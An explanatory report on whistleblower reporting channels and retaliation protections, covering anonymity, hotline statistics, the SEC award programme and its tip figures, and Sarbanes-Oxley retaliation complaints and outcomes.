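# Anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation for people who disclose technical risks

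## How reporting channels and protections against retaliation work

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned about through work. Reporting channels, such as hotlines, web forms and regulators' tip lines, let that person pass on the information, often anonymously. Anti-retaliation laws forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten or otherwise harm someone because of a report, and offer a remedy if they do. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. A European Union directive (2019) covers breaches of Union law more broadly. Its opening recital gives the usual reasoning for such protection, which is that people inside an organisation are often the first to know of a threat to the public, but fear of retaliation often keeps them quiet.

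Much of the published record on reporting channels comes from finance. Nuclear power and aviation also have channels for reports about engineering, and AI companies have begun to set up their own.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a company's accounts clerk finds an invoice for equipment that never arrived. She can report it internally, to a manager, the compliance office or the company hotline. She can report it externally, to a regulator or another designated outside body. Or she can go public, usually through the press.

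The choice affects her legal position. According to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, EU member states must encourage people to report internally first, where the employer can deal with the problem effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. But the clerk may go straight to the authorities and keep her protection. Public disclosures must meet separate conditions. In some programmes, an external report can also earn an award, which is a share of the penalties it helped to collect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

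She also has to decide whether to give her name. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows and agrees not to tell others. Many web systems let an anonymous reporter log back in to read and answer the investigator's questions. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from the large hotline vendor NAVEX, analyses 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations during 2025. At the median organisation, reporters came back to only 31% of anonymous reports, so the investigator had only the first message for the rest.

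The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports into those to investigate, refer or close. A report of a false invoice might go to internal audit, but accounting and auditing made up only 2.3% of the reports in NAVEX's data, while workplace conduct, from incivility to discrimination, made up 48%. Investigators then interview people and read records, and close the case as substantiated, unsubstantiated or lacking enough information to tell. The median case took 28 days in 2025, a week longer than the year before. EU law allows three months for follow-up, according to the European Parliament, and public authorities must tell the reporter the final outcome.

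Meanwhile, the employer may fix the problem and thank the clerk, or it may retaliate against her, most obviously by firing her. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal statutes. Its *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) lists many other forms of retaliation, including assigning duller work, ostracizing the employee, speaking badly of the employee to future employers and threatening to call the immigration authorities. The test is whether the action could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting.

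### The parts of a retaliation claim

If the company fires the clerk, she can file a complaint with OSHA within 30 to 180 days, depending on the statute. She then has to establish four things.

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of its subject, its recipient and the whistleblower's belief. Under the reasonable belief test, the law protects a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong if a person with the same knowledge could have believed the same thing. For example, a clerk who reasonably reports missing equipment keeps her protection even if the equipment turns up in another warehouse. OSHA notes an exception for truck drivers. A driver who refuses a trip because it would break a safety regulation is protected only if the trip would actually have broken one.

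She must also show that someone who made or influenced the decision to fire her knew, or at least suspected, that she had made the report. It is enough if a supervisor recommended firing her because of the report, even if the boss who made the decision did not know about it.

The third part is the harm, and the fourth is the link between the report and the harm. The statutes differ on how strong that link must be. Under the general workplace safety law, the employee must show that the firing would not have happened without the report. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and the nuclear and aviation statutes, the report need only have been a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the employer's action. Direct proof is rare, so investigators look at timing, hostile remarks, how the company treated other people who did the same thing, and whether its explanation keeps changing.

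The employer can then defend itself by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway. Under the contributing-factor statutes, it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which OSHA describes as "highly probable or reasonably certain". This is a much harder standard to meet than the employee's. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe retaliation took place, it issues a merit finding and can order the employer to restore the person's job and pay. Either side can usually object and ask for a hearing.

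Trevor Murray's case against the bank UBS shows how a few words in these tests can change the outcome. Murray was a research strategist who had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant them. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended removing him, and UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray. An appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not been required to prove retaliatory intent, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a whistleblower must prove that the report was a contributing factor but need not prove retaliatory intent.

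In February 2025 the same appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, along with $903,300 in damages and $1.77 million for legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire. The appeals court held that the report must actually have caused or helped cause the firing. OSHA's 2022 manual uses nearly the same wording that the appeals court rejected. The Supreme Court declined to take up the question in November 2025, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* page. Murray lost the award even though he had won a jury verdict and a unanimous Supreme Court ruling under the most employee-friendly test in American whistleblower law.

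### Why anonymity and legal protection conflict

Anonymity is meant to prevent retaliation, since an employer cannot single out a person it cannot identify. Legal protection mostly works afterwards, by compensating someone the employer has already harmed. To a large extent, a whistleblower cannot have both.

Part of the conflict between anonymity and protection from retaliation is procedural. OSHA accepts anonymous complaints about hazards, though it warns that a signed complaint is more likely to lead to an on-site inspection. But *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint* states that nobody can file a retaliation complaint anonymously and that OSHA will notify the employer if it investigates. Each side then responds to the other's submissions, as OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation* explains. Even a complaint that fails the first screening can expose the person who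 filed it. The employer does not receive the complaint if she agrees to let OSHA close it without a formal dismissal, but she needs a formal dismissal to challenge the decision, and if she insists on one, the employer gets a copy.

A retaliation claim depends on what the employer knew or suspected when it acted. If the clerk's anonymity held, nobody at the company knew that she was the reporter, so she cannot show that the employer knew. To win, she has to argue that her anonymity had failed before the company fired her, and coming forward afterwards does not help much.

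She can make that argument from circumstances. OSHA's manual gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, made by the only lathe operator. The employer could work out who complained, so investigators can infer that it did. They can generally make the same inference in a small company or work group where everyone knows each other. In privacy research, the anonymity set is the group of people who, from the recipient's or employer's point of view, could have made a given report. A large set gives real cover. The lathe operator is in a set of one, which gives no cover but makes it easy to prove that the employer knew. The worst position is probably in between, with perhaps five or ten candidates, because a manager could guess who made the report and the company could still deny that anyone had guessed.

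Confidential reporting eases the problem because the recipient can later confirm who reported what, and when, which an anonymous reporter may struggle to prove. The clerk would still need evidence that the people who fired her knew she had made the report.

### Four measures, and how each can mislead

Reporting channels in very different industries can be compared by the number of reports, the share acted on, the share made anonymously, and retaliation outcomes.

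The number of reports is the easiest measure to count but also the easiest to misread, because a low number can mean that there are few problems or that people are afraid to report them. The median organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, but the figure depends heavily on what the organisation records. The median was 1.06 for organisations that logged only reports from the hotline and web form, and 2.36 for those that also logged emails, letters and conversations with managers. NAVEX also leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so the benchmark excludes workplaces where everyone keeps quiet.

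There is fair evidence that a high number of reports is often a better sign than a low one. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US firms, and found that firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines. In their earlier summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. They suggest that reports let managers deal with problems before they reach court. That is plausible, but these are correlations. Well-run firms may both welcome reports and attract fewer lawsuits, and firms with weaker governance did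 use their systems less. Still, the results make it hard to treat a rise in reports as bad news in itself.

To show what share of reports they acted on, companies usually quote the substantiation rate, which is the percentage of allegations that proved at least partly correct among those investigators could decide. NAVEX's median for 2025 was 44%, with 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. The rate excludes cases closed for insufficient information. If investigators confirm 20 of 100 anonymous reports, reject 40 and close 40 for lack of detail, the substantiation rate is 33% (20 of 60), although only 20% of all the reports were confirmed.

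Investigators confirm fewer reports when they cannot question the reporter, so the gap between named and anonymous reports does not show that anonymous reporters are less truthful. Web reports are anonymous more often than phone reports, yet they are substantiated more often, at 39% against 33%. Substantiation rates also depend on who judges the reports, which in an internal channel is usually the employer. A low rate can result from a company dismissing unwelcome reports or from staff submitting weak ones.

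At the median, 55% of reports are anonymous, but the share varies with the channel. It is 71% for web forms, 50% for hotlines and 3% for everything else, mostly conversations in person. A company that replaced its phone line with a web form might well see its share jump even if its staff were no more afraid than before. Some people read the share as a measure of fear, and Gregory Keating of the law firm Littler expects anonymous reporting to keep increasing amid job insecurity and fear of retaliation. But a rise could also be good news, if it came from people who would otherwise have kept silent.

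Retaliation outcomes include how many reporters complained of retaliation, how many obtained a merit finding or a settlement, and how many got their jobs back. These figures matter most to prospective whistleblowers and are the hardest to get. Complaints of retaliation made up 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's data, and investigators substantiated 16% of those they decided. NAVEX cautions that low retaliation reporting need not mean low risk, which seems right, since someone whose company has just punished them for one report has little reason to send it another. Official statistics omit people who miss a 30-day deadline or resign quietly. They also omit reporters whose anonymity worked, so they show almost nothing of the best outcome a channel can produce.

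### Technical risk

A technical risk is a danger in how a system is built, tested or behaves that takes specialist knowledge to recognise and judge. The clerk's invoice does not involve one, because an auditor can check the delivery records in an afternoon to see whether the equipment arrived. A falsified invoice is also illegal.

An engineer might believe that the safety test for a new valve used temperatures too low to reveal how it will fail, while colleagues who have read the same results disagree in good faith. No valve has failed, there may be no rule that sets the test temperature, and the few people who can follow the argument all work on the same team. Whether her warning counts as a protected disclosure depends on the statute. An ordinary hotline investigator could not decide who is right, and her manager would probably guess who sent the report. General hotlines receive few reports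 like hers. Product quality and safety together made up 0.69% of the reports in NAVEX's data.

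## The US Securities and Exchange Commission's tip programme

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the 2008 financial crisis. The programme pays people for information that leads to large penalties, and it accepts anonymous tips. The SEC has to report to Congress on the programme every year, so there is a long public record of how many tips arrive and how many people receive money, though several of the best-known figures are misleading.

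### What earns an award

Besides the $1 million threshold, the Act requires that the person give the information voluntarily, that it be original, and that it lead to a successful enforcement action. If several people qualify in one case, they share the 10% to 30% award.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists reasons for turning down claims under these conditions. A tip is not voluntary if the person sent it after the SEC had asked them about the subject. It is not original unless it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, so people with no inside access can meet this condition, such as an investor who works out from public filings that a company's figures cannot be right. A tip did not lead to the action if the enforcement staff never received it or never used it.

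Suppose the accounts clerk with the false invoice reports it to the SEC, which wins an order for $20 million but collects only $8 million. Her award must be between $800,000 and $2.4 million. She would probably get $2.4 million, because since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that claimants should get the maximum if it is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against them. If the order had been for $900,000, she would get nothing, however good her information was.

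The SEC can reduce an award if the claimant waited too long to report, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement in the misconduct and none for interference. Claimants do not have to report internally first, but doing so can increase the award percentage, as can helping SEC staff during the investigation.

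Since an award is a share of the money collected, a very useful whistleblower can receive nothing. In one fiscal 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, pointed them to key witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not collected any money when it issued its order.

### Filing anonymously through a lawyer

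Under Dodd-Frank, a person can send a tip anonymously and still claim an award if a lawyer represents them. The lawyer submits the tip, checks the client's identity and keeps a signed copy of the form. The whistleblower must tell the SEC who they are before it pays an award, and the report then becomes confidential rather than anonymous.

The Act also forbids the SEC from releasing information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. The main exception is material that the SEC must give a defendant in a public proceeding. In its annual reports, the SEC describes award recipients without naming them or their employers.

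Most anonymous reporters in NAVEX's hotline data never came back to answer questions. A lawyer can help with this by passing questions and answers between the SEC and an anonymous whistleblower for years. That could be worth a lot, since the SEC rewards continuing help. One group of whistleblowers who shared about $12 million in fiscal 2025 had met the enforcement staff many times.

Lawyers who work for a share of the award also have a reason to turn away weak cases, which presumably spares the SEC some bad tips. But they have the same reason to turn away someone whose warning is serious but has no prospect of leading to a penalty above $1 million. The engineer worried about the valve test might struggle to find a lawyer on these terms.

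### The two people behind the record numbers

In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips, a record and 8% more than the 24,980 it received the year before. But two people sent about 12,000 of them, an average of 16 a day each. The same two people sent more than 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024 and, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, about 7,000 in fiscal 2023.

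| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two filers | From everyone else | Total awarded | People who received awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 | nearly $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 | over $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | over $60 million | 48 |

Without the two filers, both of the last two years look completely different. In fiscal 2024 the total rose by 36%, but everyone else sent about as many tips as before. In fiscal 2025 the total rose by only 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by about a third. (The SEC rounds its figures, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller or quite a lot larger.)

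The record number of tips in fiscal 2023 also looks doubtful. Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways SEC Whistleblower Annual Report* (2024) gives 12,322 tips for fiscal 2022, so the headline increase in 2023 was about 50%. Without the roughly 7,000 tips from the two filers, the 2023 total falls to about 11,400. Unless those two also sent a good number of tips in 2022, everyone else sent fewer in 2023 than in 2022.

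Awards probably did not cause the real increase in 2025, or at least not most of it. The SEC also receives complaints from people who do not file as whistleblowers, and referrals from other bodies. It counted 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2024, and the law firm Orrick (2026) reports 53,753 for fiscal 2025. The total without whistleblower tips also rose by about a third, from roughly 20,000 to 27,000. Something seems to have increased reports of every kind, including those from people who were not asking for money.

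The totals are also a poor measure of how often employees report their own companies, because anyone can send a tip, including an investor who has lost money. In fiscal 2025, people filed 28% of tips under market manipulation and 27% under offering fraud (cheating people when selling them investments). Only 11% went under corporate disclosures and financials, where the clerk's report would probably go. Whistleblowers pick these categories themselves, so if the SEC included the two filers' tips in the percentages, their choices account for nearly half the data.

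The SEC has reported how many tips the two people sent, but its 2025 report does not indicate whether any were useful. The SEC can permanently bar someone from the programme for making three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five claimants in fiscal 2025. This power may not help with such large numbers of tips, because the rule would not apply to someone who sends thousands of tips but never claims an award.

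### Awards fell, then partly recovered

The SEC told Senator Chuck Grassley that the programme had awarded more than $1.9 billion to 397 people by September 2023. In the three years since, it has awarded about $470 million to 160 more people, but very unevenly.

Total awards fell from nearly $600 million in fiscal 2023 to just over $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The fall in 2025 came entirely from smaller awards. The average award dropped from about $5.4 million to about $1.3 million, while the number of recipients rose from 47 to 48.

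A few very large awards dominate these totals. One person received $279 million in May 2023, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. That was nearly half of the year's total. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reported that two people split $98 million in fiscal 2024. Even without those two, the average award in 2024 was nearly three times as large as in 2025, so the lack of a very large award in 2025 explains only part of the drop.

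Figures for part of a year can give a misleading picture of the SEC's awards, as they did in fiscal 2026. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, with nearly 90% of the money going to three of them (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*). The final total was more than $158 million in 65 individual awards (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*), so the SEC granted well over half of the year's awards in roughly the last two months.

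Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become more "stingy". The average award in 2026 was about $2.4 million, less than half the 2024 figure, which fits that view. The SEC's counterpart for commodities and derivatives, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, awarded more than $193 million in the same year, according to Phillips & Cohen (2026), another whistleblower law firm.

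But there are other possible reasons for the low total in 2025. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026) points to a 17% cut in the agency's staff and to changed enforcement priorities. Timing must also matter, since the SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times as much as it awarded, presumably because it was still paying awards from earlier years. The SEC was not short of money. Awards come from a fund of sanctions collected from people who broke the law, and it still held $318.5 million at the end of the year.

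The SEC also made 82 preliminary determinations recommending awards in fiscal 2025. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a partner at Phillips & Cohen, saw "reason for cautious optimism" in the report, according to the firm's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). The 2026 total suggests he was right, at least about the direction.

The decline in enforcement may be a more lasting problem. The SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). In fiscal 2026 it filed only 348 and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC, 2026). Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC collected every dollar, a 30% share would be about $330 million, and the real figure will be far lower. Awards usually come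 years after the tip, so people sending good information now may have fewer penalties to share.

### Why awards divided by tips is not a success rate

In fiscal 2025, the SEC received 27,000 tips and 48 people received awards. The ratio, about one in 560, is close to meaningless as an estimate of the odds of an award, though it would put most people off submitting a tip.

Almost none of those 48 people can have sent their tips in fiscal 2025. The SEC first has to investigate, bring a case and win or settle it. It then posts a notice, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply for an award. The staff make a preliminary determination, which the claimant can contest before the SEC issues a final order. Most of the 2025 awards should therefore be compared with the much smaller numbers of tips from several years earlier. The two filers alone also nearly double the number of tips in the calculation.

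Awards are also a narrow measure of success. A tip may earn no award even if it stops a fraud, because the resulting case brings in less than $1 million, or if it leads a company to correct its accounts without a penalty. An accurate tip may also go unrewarded because someone else reported the same information first.

Dividing awards by decided claims avoids some of these problems. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, a success rate of about 15%. But that figure leaves out everyone whose tip never led to a large case, and it includes people who claim a share of cases they had nothing to do with. Some people do this repeatedly, which is why the SEC has a rule against frivolous claims.

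Cooley reports that the SEC disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without bringing an action, which was 1,095 in fiscal 2025. In the same year it filed 303 "standalone" actions, which exclude follow-up proceedings against people already found to have broken the law. These figures suggest that roughly one investigation in five led to a case, although one investigation can produce several actions and many investigations do not begin with a whistleblower. This estimate is not fairly comparable with the 44% substantiation rate in NAVEX's data, because a company can substantiate an allegation without proving it in court.

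A true success rate would be the share of all tips from one year, such as 2018, that have since contributed to an investigation, a correction or a penalty. The SEC did not publish this figure in its 2025 report.

### Do awards improve detection?

The programme's totals cannot show whether paying people helps to uncover fraud, because nobody knows how many of the tips would have arrived without payment. The best evidence comes from research on specific cases, much of it about the False Claims Act, an older law that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what the government recovers.

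In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, and identified who first exposed each one. Among the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. To see whether financial rewards mattered, they looked at healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and False Claims Act suits are common. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries.

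That is a big difference, but judging by the percentages, there were only about 17 healthcare cases, and employees exposed seven of them. False billing may also be easier for ordinary staff to notice than manipulated accounts at head office. Still, the study gives good reason to think that money would matter. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties, and an award might make up for some of that.

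Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used a stronger design in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They studied what happened after decisions by some federal appeals courts increased the financial incentives under the False Claims Act. People filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits. A larger share also ended in a settlement.

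The government joined a larger share of the suits when there was more money on offer, which is the best available answer to the common objection that awards attract weak claims. If the extra money had mainly brought in opportunists, that share should have been smaller.

It is less clear how far that result applies to the SEC. A False Claims Act suit needs a lawyer and a good deal of work, while sending the SEC a tip can take only as long as filling in a form. Two people sent the SEC 12,000 tips in a year, far more than anyone could file as lawsuits. The finding probably applies better to tips that come through a lawyer than to tips in general.

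The figures for fiscal 2023, which critics can also point to, are weak evidence that tips had got worse. The number of tips rose by half that year, while only 68 people received awards, compared with more than 100 in each of the two previous years. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023) highlighted this contrast. But most of those 68 people must have sent their information years earlier, and the two filers accounted for the whole increase in tips unless they had also filed many in 2022. The 275 denials in 2025 are better evidence that awards attract some bad claims. However, people make these claims for money after a case has ended, and the claims take up more of the award staff's time than the investigators'.

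In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) matched employees' allegations, obtained from the US government, with enforcement actions for misstated accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and employees paid larger penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. Some of this may be because more employees see signs of the worse frauds. Still, the results fit the SEC's own descriptions of whistleblowers who explain transactions and save its staff time.

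Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that awards bring in useful information about fraud. They provide much less evidence about dangers that have not yet cost anyone money, because they all use lawsuits or enforcement actions to identify useful reports.

### Contracts that stop people reporting

A tip line is of little use to employees whose contracts forbid them to contact it. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

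The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering contractor KBR. During internal investigations, KBR had required witnesses to sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined, or even dismissed, if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of any employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting, or of any case in which KBR had enforced it. KBR nevertheless paid $130,000 and changed the wording. The SEC does not have to find an employee who was silenced, which makes sense because an employee who reads such a statement and keeps quiet leaves no record of having done so.

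In a later case, two affiliated investment advisers, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million, partly over a technical problem. The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in the firm's computer models for investing by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. It also found that the firm had required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The $90 million covered both failings, so it does not show how large a penalty the required statements alone would have brought. The SEC could act on the models only because the firm managed other people's money and owed duties to its clients.

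The rule likewise protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so a contract can stop an engineer from talking to a safety regulator or a journalist without violating it. Whistleblowers relied on this rule in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts.

### Who can use Dodd-Frank's retaliation remedy

Dodd-Frank also gives whistleblowers a generous remedy if their employer retaliates. They can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and recover double their lost pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must first complain to OSHA within 180 days, and lost pay is not doubled.

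Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and the company fired him. When he sued under Dodd-Frank, the company argued that he did not count as a whistleblower, because the Act defines one as a person who provides information to the SEC. Somers replied that Dodd-Frank also forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include reports to a supervisor. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the company. The justices found the definition clear and thought it suited the Act's purpose of getting people to report to the SEC.

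To qualify for the Dodd-Frank remedy, the SEC's rules now require a person to have given the SEC the information in writing before the retaliation. An employee who tells only her manager, and contacts the SEC after the manager fires her, is too late.

The ruling therefore gives employees a strong reason to go to the SEC early. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling was partly responsible for that year's increase in tips. That is plausible, but in March 2018, a month after the ruling, the SEC also announced $83 million in awards in a single case, and the publicity could have increased tips too.

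The award rules, by contrast, give people a reason to report internally first. The SEC may increase an award for someone who used the company's internal channel, and if she contacts the SEC within 120 days of her internal report, it treats her information as having arrived on the earlier date. Waiting that long doesn't jeopardize her award, but if the company fires her before she contacts the SEC, she has no claim under Dodd-Frank. The safest course is to report to the company and the SEC on the same day, though most people probably don't do that when they first notice a problem.

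Someone who has reported only to her employer still has Sarbanes-Oxley, if she complains to OSHA in time. Somers had missed the 180-day deadline.

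## Retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An employee who reports fraud only inside her company and is fired for it usually has to rely on section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress wrote the section after an accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron in 2001. Moberly (2012), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, recounts that Sherron Watkins, an Enron accountant, warned the chief executive about the accounts and that her supervisor then tried to fire her. Enron asked its outside lawyers whether it could dismiss someone who had reported accounting fraud. They replied that neither Texas law nor any federal statute protected her.

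Whistleblower advocates had high hopes for the new law, which one of them called "the promised land". But from fiscal 2018 to 2023, OSHA found in the employee's favour in only 9 of 803 determinations. Many other employees settled and some went to court instead, so that figure makes the Act look worse than it is. Still, very few people who complain under section 806 get an official finding that their employer retaliated.

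### Who and what the Act covers

Section 806 protects an employee only if she reported what she reasonably believed to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or of a federal law on fraud against shareholders. She can report it to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor.

This list leaves out most technical risks. The engineer who thinks the valve test used the wrong temperatures has no claim under section 806 if she reports only a danger. She might have one if the company had told investors that the valve passed every relevant test, because she could then reasonably believe that the company was misleading shareholders. She would be wise to say so in her report, since judges have sometimes rejected claims from people who described a fraud without linking it to shareholders.

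### From complaint to appeal

If a company fires an accounts clerk after she tells her manager about a false invoice, she has 180 days to complain to OSHA. In 2010, Congress doubled the deadline from the original 90 days.

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) describes what happens after an employee files a complaint. OSHA informs the SEC and sends the complaint to the employer, which has 20 days to respond. OSHA then dismisses the complaint without investigating if the employee has not set out the basic parts of a retaliation claim, or if the employer's response proves that it would have fired the employee anyway.

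Otherwise OSHA investigates. According to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, the clerk can answer the employer's statement, and the investigator may interview her, her managers and other employees, review documents and sometimes try to arrange a settlement. OSHA's rules for section 806 give it 60 days from the complaint to issue written findings. In 2018, determinations took an average of 272 days across all the statutes OSHA enforces, according to another law firm, Ogletree Deakins.

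If OSHA finds that the clerk's complaint has merit, she should get her job back with the seniority she would have had, her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal and expert witness fees. OSHA can order the company to take her back immediately, even if it appeals, unless it shows that she would be a security risk. Immediate reinstatement is a powerful remedy in principle, because appeals can last for years.

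Either side has 30 days to ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh. The loser can then ask the department's Administrative Review Board to take the case, though the board can refuse. After that, the case can go to a federal appeals court.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009) that the judges took about nine months per case on average in fiscal 2007, with a range from ten days to about three years. The review board took from 30 days to more than five years.

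The clerk can sue in federal district court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint and she has not caused the delay in bad faith. Lawyers call this a "kick-out". The court considers the case from the beginning, and she can ask for a jury. The average OSHA investigation in 2018 lasted well over 180 days, so many people could have gone to court before OSHA had decided anything.

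### Why employees lost in the first three years

Moberly collected every Labor Department decision on section 806 from the Act's first three years, more than 700, and recorded the reasons given in each. Most earlier studies of employment cases used either published decisions, which may not be typical, or government data that gave outcomes without reasons.

During those years, 491 employees complained to OSHA. OSHA resolved 361 of the cases and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges decided 93 appeals and found for the employee in six, or 6.5%.

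Most employees lost before anyone had decided whether the company had retaliated. Of the cases that employees lost, OSHA rejected about two-thirds on legal grounds, and the judges rejected about 95%. Moberly found three main obstacles:

- **The deadline.** Missing the 90-day limit accounted for 18% of employees' losses at OSHA and a third of their losses before the judges, who rarely excused a late complaint.
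- **The employer.** The Act mentions contractors, subcontractors and agents of public companies, but the judges consistently refused to protect employees of privately held contractors and subsidiaries.
- **The report.** Judges and the review board wanted employees to have been extremely specific about the illegal activity. They also refused to protect people who had reported fraud in general rather than fraud related to securities.

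The clerk's complaint could easily have failed at the third obstacle, because she told her manager that an invoice was false and probably didn't think to mention the shareholders.

Moberly also argued that OSHA had misapplied the burden of proof. In cases that reached the question of whether the report had contributed to the firing, employees won 10.7% of the time before OSHA and 55.6% of the time before judges. OSHA may well have been too strict, as Moberly thought, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Employees won only six cases before the judges in total, so 55.6% must mean five out of nine. People who go through with a hearing also tend to have better evidence.

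Some employers' lawyers complained that the Act's protections were too broad, and one wrote in 2005 that the cost of defending claims was draining innocent companies. On this view, employees rarely won early cases because many of their claims were weak. Moberly partly agreed, suggesting that advocates had raised employees' expectations and that some employees had then brought claims at the edge of what the Act covered.

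So few of the claims were decided on the facts that the study cannot show how many were weak. A claim filed on day 91 was too late even if the company had retaliated. The number of cases lost because of the deadline alone suggests that the Act failed to protect at least some people with good claims.

Several of these obstacles have since shrunk. Besides extending the deadline, Congress made clear in 2010 that the Act covers many subsidiaries of public companies, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it protects employees of their contractors. In his 2012 article, Moberly was also encouraged that new Labor Department appointees were more sympathetic to whistleblowers. If narrow readings of the law had been the main reason for the low success rate, the rate should have risen after these changes.

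### Outcomes from 2018 to 2023

The share of merit findings did not rise. OSHA publishes its determinations for each statute, and the table below totals six years of them for Sarbanes-Oxley and the whistleblower provisions for aviation (AIR21) and nuclear power (the Energy Reorganization Act, or ERA).

| Outcome, fiscal 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley | AIR21 (aviation) | ERA (nuclear) | All statutes |
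|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 9 (1.1%) | 13 (2.7%) | 2 (1.3%) | 203 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 156 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) | 43 (27.0%) | 4,570 (24.0%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58.0%) | 330 (68.2%) | 91 (57.2%) | 10,808 (56.9%) |
| Kick-out to federal court | 89 (11.1%) | 0 | 6 (3.8%) | 325 (1.7%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10.3%) | 60 (12.4%) | 17 (10.7%) | 3,097 (16.3%) |
| Total determinations | 803 | 484 | 159 | 19,003 |

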